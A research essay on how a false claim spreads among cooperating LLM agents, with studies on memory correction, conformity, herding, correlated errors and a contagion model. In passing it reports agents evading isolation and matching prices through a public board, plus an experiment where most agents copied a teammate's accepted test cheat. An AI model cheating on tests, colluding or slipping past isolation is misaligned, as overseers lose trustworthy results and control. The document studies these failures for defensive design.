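Agents can avoid repeated rewording by leaving their work in a file. Anthropic recommends that subagents save some outputs to external storage and pass the lead agent a short reference, to minimise what it calls the "game of telephone". The hospital's planner could then open the researcher's original notes and read any caveats, but if the notes gave 5 days without a caveat, it would read the same wrong figure.

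A false claim is harder to catch in code. If the planner writes a small program to schedule repeat orders and sets the delivery time to 5, the program can use that number for months without any agent reading it and having a chance to doubt it.

Agents are getting better at building on each other's code, which gives false claims more chances to spread this way. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), each group of up to 80 agents built a computer game in a shared repository. Agents running two older models had trouble merging their contributions. Two newer models merged most of theirs, largely because each agent stuck to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined frequent merging with substantial work on files other agents had written. Developers would want this, but it also means that many agents can build on one agent's wrong assumption. In *Lessons from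 Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson has a similar worry about misaligned behaviour, which he thinks a shared codebase or a widely visited website could trigger in many agents at once.

### Content that leaves and returns through search

Suppose the hospital publishes its purchasing notes and a price-comparison site copies the 5-day figure. When the researcher looks up the supplier next year, it finds two pages that agree, both based on its own guess. Li and colleagues describe the same loop inside a system, where an early error is stored as an assumption and later reappears as apparent corroboration.

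*LaunderBench* (2026) tests whether research agents notice this kind of dependence. In its opening example, every page an agent finds gives 1204 as the founding date of Veramoor, a fictional place, but all the citations lead back to one anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. The facts are invented so that a model can't rely on what it learned in training. The test also includes matched claims with solid sources, so an agent can't score well by doubting everything.

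This route is hard to cover in a short trial because the figure may take months to come back. The hospital could exclude its own publications from the researcher's results, but that wouldn't exclude the comparison site. Someone would have to trace the figure to its origin.

### Withdrawing a false claim

If the researcher notices its mistake a minute after messaging the summariser, it can send a correction to the only agent that has the figure. But any number of agents may have read a claim stored in memory or in a file, and whatever they built on it can remain after the claim is corrected, as Henderson and Nagpal warned about saved plans.

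Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, used a simulated supply-chain assistant to measure how outdated conclusions in memory affect later answers. In each of 50 runs, the assistant received 24 facts, six of them wrong. It answered yes-or-no questions and stored its conclusions. In the main setup, an audit corrected each wrong fact 20 steps after it arrived. When an outdated conclusion remained in memory, the assistant answered later questions with 90.7% accuracy. Removing that conclusion raised accuracy to 99.6%. Longer delays before the correction made the problem worse, because the assistant had stored more conclusions based on the error.

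Correcting an error does not require redoing everything that came after it. Suppose the planner decided to order gloves today because stock was low and a price rise was coming, either of which was reason enough. If the price rise turns out to be false, the decision still stands. In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, only about a quarter of the conclusions descended from a corrected fact needed repair. A model recorded which facts materially supported each conclusion. In the longest chains of reasoning, these records covered about half of the descendants but at least 95% of the wrong ones. Randomly chosen links, equal in number and accuracy, found only about two-thirds of the wrong ones. Good records of support can therefore be much smaller than a full history, at least where the rules connecting facts to conclusions are as clear as in this experiment.

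Deleting a bad entry may not be enough. In one *MemShift* (2026) test, software deleted outdated memories after a definition changed, and the memory system Mem0 then gave the correct new answer only 25–31% of the time. Corrections can also be partial or temporary. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent whose memory placed it in the wrong room and misdescribed the contents of a pot. An observation contradicted both claims, but the update fixed only the room. The room error later came back, while the claim about the pot became vague and then disappeared without being corrected.

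Keeping the source next to a claim makes the claim easier to correct. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), models that had the original source could recheck a wrong stored total and recover the true one. Without the source, they repeated the wrong value or declined to answer, even after someone pointed out the error. Keeping the source helps particularly with accidental errors, because if an attacker planted the source too, a recheck might only confirm the false figure.

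### A register of assumptions

The map depends on assumptions about where information goes. Analysts can list these assumptions, each with a test and the result that would prove it wrong.

| Assumption | Test | The assumption fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Every channel is known | Put a unique nonsense phrase in one agent's notes and search the other agents' inputs for it | The phrase arrives by a route that isn't on the map |
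| Agents meant to be isolated are isolated | Instruct one agent to get the phrase to another through any service they share | The second agent receives it |
| Sources travel with claims | Take 50 figures from finished plans and trace each to its original page | Some figures have no recorded path to a page |
| Memory can be corrected | Seed a false delivery time, let several orders build on it, correct it, then ask questions that depend on it | Answers or plans still reflect the old figure |
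| The orchestrating agent sees what its subagents saw | Remove the delivery time from a subagent's pages and ask the orchestrator where the reported figure came from | The orchestrator can't tell that the figure has no source |

Testers can only use the nonsense phrase to find channels that carry text. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, Anthropic had agents compete as sellers and then removed every direct way for them to communicate. The agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. Testers could look for such channels by checking whether agents behave unusually alike, but copies of one model often do so even without a channel between them. When Anthropic asked agents for short stories without suggesting a subject, several agents in several separate runs chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". A fair test therefore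 needs a comparison group of agents that run at different times and share nothing.

The hospital's testers should check that the agents are isolated, because agents designed to be isolated may still be able to communicate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another communicated during an evaluation in July 2026. The test should cover shared caches, logs and software stores, and should let the sending agent look for routes the testers haven't thought of. A pass would not rule out a route that this agent failed to find.

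Tracing a claim to its source is harder than checking that a citation exists. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists reliable tracing through paraphrase, summary, memory and reuse by other agents as an open problem. A claim may also have more support than its citation shows. Liu and Zhao found support elsewhere in the earlier conversation for about 60% of the memories whose own citations were insufficient. A figure that fails the tracing test may therefore still be true, but the hospital shouldn't order based on it until someone has checked. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that, in five-stage pipelines, it can help to attach labels that keep a claim's source and support status with it. The labels don't establish whether the claim is true.

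The last assumption fails in most systems with an orchestrator. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) compares the orchestrator to an employer who can't watch the staff. The paper identifies three things the orchestrator can't readily see. The first is material in a subagent's context window that the orchestrator never received. The second is how the model reached its answer, which its parameters don't show in a readable form. The third is the subagent's reasoning, which may stay hidden, and the subagent may have composed its explanation afterwards.

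Economists distinguish hidden information, such as a seller's knowledge that a used car is faulty, from hidden action, such as an employee's lack of effort. Incentives can help with hidden action. In Rauba and colleagues' example, a mine owner can't see how hard a miner works, but a bonus for finding gold makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

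The comparison fits deception better than accidental error. Rauba and colleagues consider unequal information harmless by itself if the agents report truthfully and share the orchestrator's goals. A subagent that invents a delivery time makes a false report even though it has no goal of its own to advance. In this case the orchestrator needs access to the pages the subagent read, including the one that gives no delivery time.

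## When does one agent believe another?

A false delivery time that reaches the planner does no harm if the planner checks it or leaves it alone. Harm begins with adoption, when the planner treats the figure as true. Anyone who connects agents makes assumptions about when that will happen, usually without writing them down. The hospital's team would be making at least five:

- Receivers notice contradictions. If two agents report different delivery times, the planner will see that one of them must be wrong.
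- Receivers discount unreliable senders. If the researcher has been wrong before, the planner will give its figures less weight.
- Agents listen to a lone correct colleague. If only the reviewer has seen the supplier's page, the others will change the plan when it speaks up.
- Agreement is evidence. If three agents give 5 days, the figure is more likely to be right than if one does.
- A rejected claim does no more harm. Once the reviewer has struck out the 5, nobody will use it.

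Researchers have tested each of these, or something close to it, and each fails under conditions that a real system could easily meet.

A model can give up a correct answer when other models disagree with it. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) put questions to 23 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), then asked again with other models' supposed answers in the prompt. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, one wrong peer made the models switch to its answer on 11.2% of the questions they had got right, and four unanimous peers did so on 22.8%. On SimpleQA, which asks for short facts and offers no options, the figures were 42.5% and 71.0%. Models gave way most often on SimpleQA when the answer was a number. A delivery time is such an answer, and an agent can't work it out for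 itself.

### Contradictions and bad advice

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on whether a model notices contradictions between its sources. A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not observe. It relied on four scouts, whose reports the experimenters had scripted. Each scout reported on part of the world, such as the speed of one route, with some overlap between scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision. Nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable.

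The listener can detect the liar because the scouts' reports overlap. If one scout reports that a road is clear and another reports a jam, the listener knows only that one of them is wrong. If a third scout also reports the jam, the listener has a reason to suspect the first. Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules, one that averaged all the reports and one that excluded the liar as soon as two other scouts had contradicted it. At high rates of lying, the accuracy of routing decisions stayed near 0.85 for Mythos 5 and fell to about 0.62 for Sonnet models. Newer models generally performed closer to a listener that knows which scout to ignore.

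So a model can catch a false report without a warning, at least if the system gives it something to compare the report with, but many systems don't. At the hospital, only the researcher has read the supplier's pages. The planner receives one figure and nothing to compare it with, so Mythos 5 would have no advantage there. For each important claim, the hospital's team should therefore write down whether a second agent has seen the evidence directly.

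Recognising bad information and acting on that recognition are also different abilities. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave agents an adviser that either helped or misled them. The agents ran on six frontier models and had to find a safe download among malicious websites, pick the best offer from listings that included a scam, or choose the one code change that repaired a security hole. Without advice, the models succeeded between 67% and 74% of the time on average. Good advice raised their success rate by an average of 19.9 percentage points, and malicious advice lowered it by 40.6.

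Yet when Robinson and colleagues prompted the models to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, the ratings averaged −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for good advice. The models could tell the two apart, but often didn't do so unless prompted for a rating. There were only 24 tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain. Anthropic reached a similar view of its own models, which have abstract knowledge that sources have incentives but aren't disposed to act on it without prompting. The hospital's reviewer might well rate "5 days" as doubtful if prompted to, but in the original chain it is prompted only to check whether the plan matches the summary.

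### The agent that knows better

Suppose the reviewer has seen the right figure and the other four agents have not. Psychologists study this situation with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts that everyone in a group shares favour the wrong option. The facts that point to the right option are each known to only one member, so the group can't use them until somebody brings them up.

Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four agents, which discussed two options in scenarios such as hiring or buying property and then voted. It ran 400 episodes per model. A single agent that held all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so in about 85% of episodes, and groups running other models in 17–36%, below the 50% expected by chance. The shared evidence had led these groups towards the wrong option, and discussion usually didn't correct the error.

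Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, had found much the same earlier in the year with HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time and single agents with all the facts 80.7%. One task asks four agents where to evacuate a town. They all know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that North Hill has only a school without privacy and a mudslide on its walking trails. Each agent also knows one more thing:

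- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. No agent can work that out alone.

The agents in HiddenBench combined facts well enough once someone had stated them. But they mostly failed to ask what the others knew, settled early on what they had in common, and did worse as groups grew. People have the same weakness. On three of the tasks, human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, against 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start. A threat model that assumes the other agents will listen therefore also assumes that the agent with the decisive fact will mention it. The hospital's summariser may have seen that no page gave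 a delivery time but not thought it worth mentioning.

Knowing which agent is the expert does not ensure that a team follows it either. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four rank 15 items by their usefulness after a yacht fire, and gave only one member the US Coast Guard's reasoning. The team's error was 56% larger than the expert's when nobody identified the expert, and 59% larger when everyone knew who it was. These teams used small, older models. Stronger models benefited from knowing the expert on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge. Teams scored 28% without guidance and 36% when told which member was strongest on each question, but they would have scored 47.5% if they had made perfect use of that member.

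The transcripts suggest this happened because the other agents tended to propose a middle position instead of deferring to the expert. In two of the three ranking tasks, teams that compromised more fell significantly further behind their expert. If the reviewer insists on 25 days and the rest of the team on 5, a compromise of 15 means the supplies arrive 10 days late.

A single correct peer can make a model less likely to adopt the majority's wrong answer. When Hussain and Nielbo replaced one of four wrong peers with a correct one, the share of correct answers that models abandoned for the majority's wrong answer fell from 71.0% to 54.9% on SimpleQA. A dissenter who gave a different wrong answer made almost no difference, so the content of the objection helped rather than the disagreement itself.

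### Why more suspicion is not the answer

To other agents, an agent with the decisive fact looks much like a lying scout, because each is a single source that contradicts several others. A planner that demands more evidence before accepting a lone claim will reject the liar more often, but it will also reject the reviewer who has read the supplier's page more often. A more trusting planner will accept both more often. Anthropic compares this to turning a single dial, which can fix one failure only by making the other worse.

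To measure the trade-off, Hussain and Nielbo scored each model on resistance, the share of its correct answers that it kept when all its peers were wrong, and on receptivity, the share of its wrong answers that it corrected when all its peers were right. They then tested five prompts meant to stop models from conforming to their peers. Every prompt that clearly raised resistance also lowered receptivity, including one they had written specifically to avoid this. The strongest earlier method, Reflection, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points but lowered receptivity by 15.3. It would therefore improve accuracy only in a system where a correct agent among wrong peers is at least about twice as common as a wrong agent among correct peers, and most designers hope to build systems where it is less common.

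A similar calculation applies to a reminder that Robinson and colleagues added, which said that advice might be helpful or manipulative. It recovered 18.1 points under malicious advice and lost 15.6 under good advice. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the reminder helps overall only when more than 46% of the advice is malicious. They also built software that has the model choose an action without seeing the advice and, in a separate step, rate the advised action without seeing the adviser's argument. This recovered 36.4 points and lost 17.2, so it would help overall once about a third of the advice was malicious. The software is a better choice than the reminder, but still a poor one for a hospital whose agents are usually right.

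Information from outside the conversation can improve both resistance and receptivity. When Hussain and Nielbo's models reasoned before answering, they gained 7.2 points of resistance and 9.6 of receptivity on subjects such as mathematics, where they could derive the answer. Reasoning made no clear difference on subjects that depend on recall. The hospital's planner can recheck its arithmetic this way, but it can't derive a supplier's delivery time, so somebody has to look that up.

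Mythos 5 did best in both of Anthropic's experiments, which also suggests that a model's level of suspicion doesn't fully explain the results. A model that was merely more suspicious should have done worse in the hidden-profile task. Mythos 5 seems to have been better at judging which claims deserved trust, and nobody has yet shown which part of its training produced that ability.

### When agents agree

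Agents can agree on a falsehood because they made the same mistake separately or because one copied another. Cutting the connections between agents prevents copying, but not mistakes they would have made anyway.

Two agents can make the same error without communicating. If they are built on the same model, they share its parameters and differ only in their context and scaffolding, so when they receive similar text they will assign similar probabilities to what comes next. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on building a game, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code, "mvp-game-loop". If the hospital added a second researcher on the same model and it read the same page with no delivery time, it could easily invent "5 days" too.

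*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts a number on the loss. Nine models judged 1,000 items, and the correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391, where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 identical ones. A standard formula converts a panel of k judges with average correlation φ into an equivalent number of independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

The nine judges together provided about as much information as two independent judges. If the correlation between their errors stayed at 0.391, adding more judges could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

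Different models also share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some wrong answers are attractive, and models trained on much the same text tend to choose the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, the more accurate models were harder to talk out of a right answer, but accurate models may also share more of their remaining errors, so better models may not solve the problem.

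Shared mistakes also defeat the method that Anthropic's listener used. If two researchers both write "5 days", the planner has no contradiction to notice. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use "false agreement" to mean two models accepting the same false claim. They showed models pairs of opposite statements, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If a model accepts both, software can detect the contradiction without doing any arithmetic. But a model that accepts only the false statement is consistent, so its answer looks like a correct one.

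Among 15 open-weight models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Half the statements tested were false by design, so the figure would be lower in ordinary work. If one checker wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, the share that both accept could range from 0.5%, if their errors are independent, to 5%, if the first accepts every false claim that the second does. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors but barely changed how often both accepted a false claim.

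Copying is the other source of agreement, and the evidence is mixed on whether it misleads models more readily than it corrects them. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four small open models the answers of six simulated peers. The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when the peers were divided and 62.9% when the peers were unanimously wrong. They corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers when the peers were divided, and only 51.5% when the peers were unanimously right. Hussain and Nielbo's larger models were easier to correct than to mislead. On MMLU, they corrected 59.6% of their wrong answers when peers were unanimously right and abandoned 22.8% of their correct ones when peers were unanimously wrong. The two studies used different models, questions and prompts, so the title of Qu and colleagues' paper is probably too general. In both, though,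 models often followed a unanimous group that was wrong.

Copying becomes herding when each agent's choice adds to the evidence that later agents see. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted a well-known experiment on music markets to 168,480 agents running on 13 models. Each agent chose four of 48 unfamiliar songs by title, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Some agents saw how many recommendations every song already had. The researchers ran many copies of this market, each starting with no recommendations.

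When counts were visible, different songs won in different copies of the market. When the list also put popular songs first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal to independent agents did, for all 13 models. In the original human experiment, popularity moved closer to independent taste over time in 15 of 16 markets. The models showed no consistent correction of this kind, not even the more capable ones, which herded less.

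The experiment measured taste in songs, which has no true answer the way a delivery time does. The comparison with people is also loose, because the human participants heard music and chose what to download. But the mechanism carries over. If the hospital's shared memory displayed "used in 40 orders" next to the 5-day figure, an agent could take this as 40 confirmations when it was one guess copied 39 times.

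### After a rejection

The figure may still cause problems after the reviewer rejects it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives some reason to think so, from experiments on cheating. Agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so honest code always failed it. The instructions forbade them to tailor code to the tests and told them to stop and report any task they couldn't complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Once a shared record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated.

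Vaid then had an AI reviewer read the submissions. It rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the record afterwards still cheated. In another experiment, telling agents in one line that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. When an honest agent's warning came before the system had accepted the cheat, 20% of agents then cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning accompanied an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

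These experiments measure behaviour rather than false belief. An agent that copies the cheat need not be wrong about anything, since the copied code does pass the test. Vaid suggests that an acceptance works as permission and that the record also shows agents how to cheat. Only the second idea has an obvious counterpart for a rejected delivery time, which remains in the text for any agent that needs a number. We can't infer from the cheating rates how often agents would reuse it.

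*When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) tests false claims more directly. Four models wrote short articles over five rounds from a mixture of accurate and inaccurate sources. In one version, each round's articles became sources for the next round, and in the other, outside material replaced them. By the last round, complete false claims appeared 7.29 percentage points more often in the version that reused articles, although its articles endorsed them 8.33 points less often. An article can attribute a false claim to someone without endorsing it and still leave every detail available to the next writer. Similarly, a note in the hospital's memory that reads "5 days according to one report, unconfirmed" would leave the figure available to the next agent.

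Liu also tried removing the false details from the reused articles. This changed little across the main set of facts because outside sources kept supplying the same claims. Deleting an internal copy doesn't help much if the researcher will find the figure again on a comparison site.

Rejecting a claim can also cause errors. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) asked ten open models to choose the candidate with priority or, if none had it, the one with the highest score. Then they withdrew the statement that the chosen candidate had priority. When another candidate had the highest score, the models correctly changed their answer 93.1% of the time. When the original candidate also had the highest score, so the answer should have stayed the same, accuracy fell from 100% to 46.7%. A short written explanation before the answer raised this to 74.5%. Similarly,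 if the hospital's planner has two reasons to order gloves today, each sufficient on its own, it might cancel the order on learning that one of them is false.

### From a lying scout to an honest mistake

Many of these experiments use a liar or a malicious adviser, and the hospital's researcher is neither. For a single claim the difference hardly matters, because the planner sees only the words "5 days", not how the researcher arrived at them. The peers in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment had no motives, since they were just answers that the experimenters had written into a prompt, and models still followed them. So it is reasonable to expect that agents will readily adopt hallucinated claims too, and that a capable model can catch one that conflicts with two independent reports.

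A sender's track record is a much weaker guide to hallucinations than to lies. All the lies in Anthropic's experiment came from one scout, so a listener that ignored that scout avoided every false report. But any of the hospital's five agents can hallucinate, and an agent's reliability may depend on the question. The researcher may be right whenever a page gives a delivery time and wrong only when the page doesn't, so the planner would lose many correct figures by ignoring it altogether. Rare errors also give the planner little to learn from. If the researcher invents a delivery time on one order in 200, the chance that 15 orders contain no invented figure is 0.995¹⁵, or about 93%.

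The other three scouts always told the truth, so the results are probably too optimistic for agents that share a model. If two such agents hallucinate the same figure, a rule that excludes any agent contradicted by two others will exclude the one that is right. The tests are too harsh in another respect. The fourth scout lied about things that mattered to the decision, and the adviser in Robinson and colleagues' tests knew the right answer and argued against it, whereas a hallucination may concern a detail that nobody uses.

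An honest agent may also reveal its error if asked. If the planner asks which page gave the delivery time, the researcher might answer that none did, or it might invent one. The hospital's testers could find out which it does by asking that question every time they seed an error. They should spread the seeded errors across all five agents, tie most of them to gaps in the suppliers' pages, and give two agents the same wrong figure in some runs.

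## How does the layout of a system affect the spread?

Even if the hospital's five agents all believed their colleagues equally readily, the invented delivery time would spread differently in a chain than in a mesh. A chain has four links, and each agent reads at most one other, whereas a mesh has 20 links, so the planner could read "5 days" from four agents in the same round. Xie and colleagues built a mathematical model, similar to a model of an infectious disease, that tries to separate the effect of how readily an agent adopts a claim from the effect of how many agents it reads.

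### The model

In this model, an agent has adopted a claim if it asserts the claim or relies on it. An agent relies on a claim if its output would no longer hold up were the claim removed from its input or replaced with the opposite.

The model follows one false claim. For each agent i it tracks sᵢ, the probability that the agent has adopted the claim by a given round. The average of these probabilities over all agents is the system's coverage. Three things determine how coverage changes:

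- β (beta) is the chance that a reader adopts the claim from one neighbour that holds it, in one round.
- δ (delta) is the recovery rate, the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in one round, for example because it checks a source or corrects itself.
- A is a table of who reads whom. The entry aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose β is 0.3 and the planner reads three agents that all hold the claim. It resists each of them with probability 0.7 and all three with probability 0.7³, or about 0.34, so it adopts the claim with probability 0.66. The update rule does this calculation for every agent in every round:

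new sᵢ = (1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)[1 − Π(1 − β aᵢⱼ sⱼ)]

The first term is the probability that the agent already held the claim and kept it. The second is the probability that it didn't hold the claim and adopted it from at least one neighbour. Π is the product over all other agents j.

Under the rule, each neighbour has an independent chance of persuading the reader. A planner that has just rejected "5 days" from one agent is as likely as before to accept it from the next. β and δ also stay constant, although a real agent's caution may depend on its role or the stage of the work.

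### The warning condition

While few agents hold the claim, the rule simplifies to an almost linear one. Xie and colleagues derive from it a condition for early growth:

β × ρ(A) > δ

Here ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the table A. To see what that means, give every agent the number 1. In each round, replace an agent's number with the sum of the numbers of the agents it reads. Over many rounds the numbers grow by some average factor per round, and that factor is the spectral radius. (Formally, it is the largest absolute value among the table's eigenvalues.)

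In a five-agent mesh, each agent reads the four others, so the numbers go from 1 to 4 to 16 and the radius is 4. For a hub that exchanges messages with four other agents, the radius is 2. In a one-way chain of five agents, the first agent reads no other agent, so its number drops to 0 after one round. The second agent's number drops to 0 a round later, and after five rounds all the numbers are 0, so the radius is 0.

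Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ for several layouts of five agents, and found β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 for the mesh. There, βρ(A) = 0.37 × 4 = 1.48, which is far above δ, so the condition predicts growth. The growth factor per round is (1 − δ) + βρ(A) = 0.975 + 1.48, or about 2.46. If one agent holds the claim at the start, about two and a half agents hold it after one round, which is 49% coverage. At that rate, about six agents would hold it after the second round, but the system has only five. The full rule gives 78% coverage after the second round, because agents that already hold the claim can't adopt it again.

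| Layout of five agents | Links | Spectral radius | β | δ | Predicted early growth per round | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 4 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 92% |
| Star | 8 | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 2.34 | 100% |
| Mesh | 20 | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 2.46 | 98% |

### Why the condition misses a chain

The claim reached 92% of agents in the chain, even though a growth factor of 0.995 means that it should slowly fade. A chain of three agents with the same β and δ is enough to show why. The first agent holds the claim at the start.

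| Round | First agent | Second agent | Third agent | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.920 | 0 | 64% |
| 2 | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.846 | 94% |

The spectral radius describes growth that continues round after round, which requires a loop through which a claim can return to an agent that passed it on earlier and spread again. In a one-way chain, growth stops when the claim reaches the last agent, but by then almost every agent has adopted it. The model predicts that the claim will eventually fade. However, at a recovery rate of 0.005, the first agent would still have about a 50% chance of holding the claim after 138 rounds, and the hospital's buyer would have placed the order long before then.

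The paper's appendix defines the chain as one-way, which makes its radius 0, but doesn't discuss the consequence. It reports checks of the condition only for stars and meshes. The condition is a poor guide to spread in a short job. If the second agent in the chain also replies to the first, the radius rises from 0 to 1 and triggers the warning, although coverage was already approaching 94% without the reply.

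The condition can also give a false alarm. When Xie and colleagues turned on their own protective layer, the condition still predicted growth in both systems they checked, but final coverage was only 4–18%. The estimated recovery rate in these tests was zero, so even a tiny β was enough to satisfy the condition. They describe the indicator as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

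Other researchers have found the same limitation. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, derive a similar threshold, but it applies only if the network is irreducible, which here means that every agent can reach every other by some route. A one-way chain does not meet this condition. Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, compared three layouts and found that a chain had the smallest spectral radius, on a related measure, but the largest accumulated error. They call this the "stability paradox".

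Parks and Alharthi measured how accidental errors accumulated as a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, updated a short record 12 times according to fixed rules. They planted no mistakes in these runs. Total error averaged 2,094 in the chain, 1,241 in the mesh and 1,184 in the star. Each agent in the chain added its own errors to those it inherited. The star and mesh combined the work of four agents at every step, so some errors cancelled out. The layouts therefore also differed in how many agents worked at each step, and a chain with four agents per step might have done as well.

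A better method for chains is to follow the claim along the routes it can take. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) run the same task with and without a planted error and use another model to score how much each agent's input and output changed. They use these scores to estimate how strongly each agent passes on a change, then multiply the estimates along each path through the system and add up the results. The method can handle feedback loops because it counts each repeat as a separate step and the number of steps is finite.

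Yu and colleagues ranked the tested conditions by predicted sensitivity. Across six workflows and three Qwen models, their ranking had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured one, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the outcome directly. Their score predicts how much the final output will change, not the probability that the task will fail.

Their method also accounts for where the error starts and whose output matters. At the hospital, the buyer's output matters most. If each agent in the chain reads its predecessor once and β is 0.92, the buyer adopts the researcher's figure with probability 0.92⁴, or 72%, although average coverage is 85%. If the buyer also reads the researcher's notes in the shared memory, that direct route alone raises the probability to at least 92%. The memory also lets every agent read every other, which would raise the spectral radius from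 0 to 4. A map that omitted the memory would therefore underestimate the spread.

### What β and δ were measured on

To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues used a random, meaningless codeword. They counted an agent as having adopted it if the agent's output contained the exact string. This cleanly measures whether text passes between agents, but an agent has no reason to doubt the codeword and can't check it against anything. A β of 0.92 therefore doesn't mean that agents believe 92% of false claims.

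The close fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because for each layout two adjustable numbers had to match a curve with only four points, averaged over 20 trials. The fitting started every agent at the same average level of adoption, whereas the worked examples above start with one agent that is certain to hold the claim. The examples show how the rule behaves but are not forecasts.

β is supposed to describe the agents and A the layout, but the estimated β falls from 0.92 in the chain to 0.37 in the mesh. One possible reason is that repeated copies persuade less than the model assumes. At β = 0.37, an agent surrounded by four neighbours that all hold the claim adopts it with probability 1 − 0.63⁴, or 84%. That is slightly less than the 92% for an agent in the chain that reads one neighbour. If the extra copies add little, the fitting procedure has to lower β to compensate. In practice,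 a team that has measured β in a chain can't use it to predict what will happen in a mesh.

### Six frameworks

Xie and colleagues also planted a meaningful false claim, an outdated notice about where to find data, in teams of three or four agents. They built the teams with six common software frameworks: LangChain and MetaGPT as chains, LangGraph and CrewAI as stars, and AutoGen and CAMEL as meshes. In five frameworks, every agent ended up adopting the claim. In LangChain, an average of 89.2% did, with large differences between runs.

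The layouts differed mainly in how coverage rose. In the chains, it rose step by step as each agent took its turn. In the stars, it jumped once the hub adopted the claim and passed it on, and in the meshes it was nearly complete within three messages. Several teams included an agent assigned to review the work, but the claim still spread to every agent.

A layout's name doesn't always show what each agent can read. In both "chains", later agents could read the accumulated work of earlier stages, not only the last message. In a strict chain, the hospital's summariser could stop the figure by leaving it out, but a planner with access to earlier work could still find it in the researcher's notes.

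Xie and colleagues also measured how much erroneous content the system had accumulated by the time they intervened. The average was 1.0 round at step 2, 2.9 rounds at step 4 and 3.9 rounds at step 6. A later correction therefore has more to undo, as Chae and colleagues found with conclusions stored in memory. But erroneous content would be expected to grow with time, and the figures don't show how often a correction succeeded.

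### Hub or leaf

In a star layout, how far a false claim spreads depends heavily on where it starts. In LangGraph, a claim planted at the hub reached 100% of agents, while one planted at a leaf (any other agent) reached 9.7%. In CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. The hub writes to every agent, while a leaf must first convince the hub.

The leaf figures are surprisingly low, given that the leaf that received the claim already makes up 25% of a four-agent team. Perhaps the hub often gave that agent nothing to do, or the agent didn't use the claim in its work. The linear version of the model correctly predicts more spread from the hub than from a leaf, but it predicts a much smaller gap because it gives the hub of a four-agent star only about 1.7 times the weight of a leaf.

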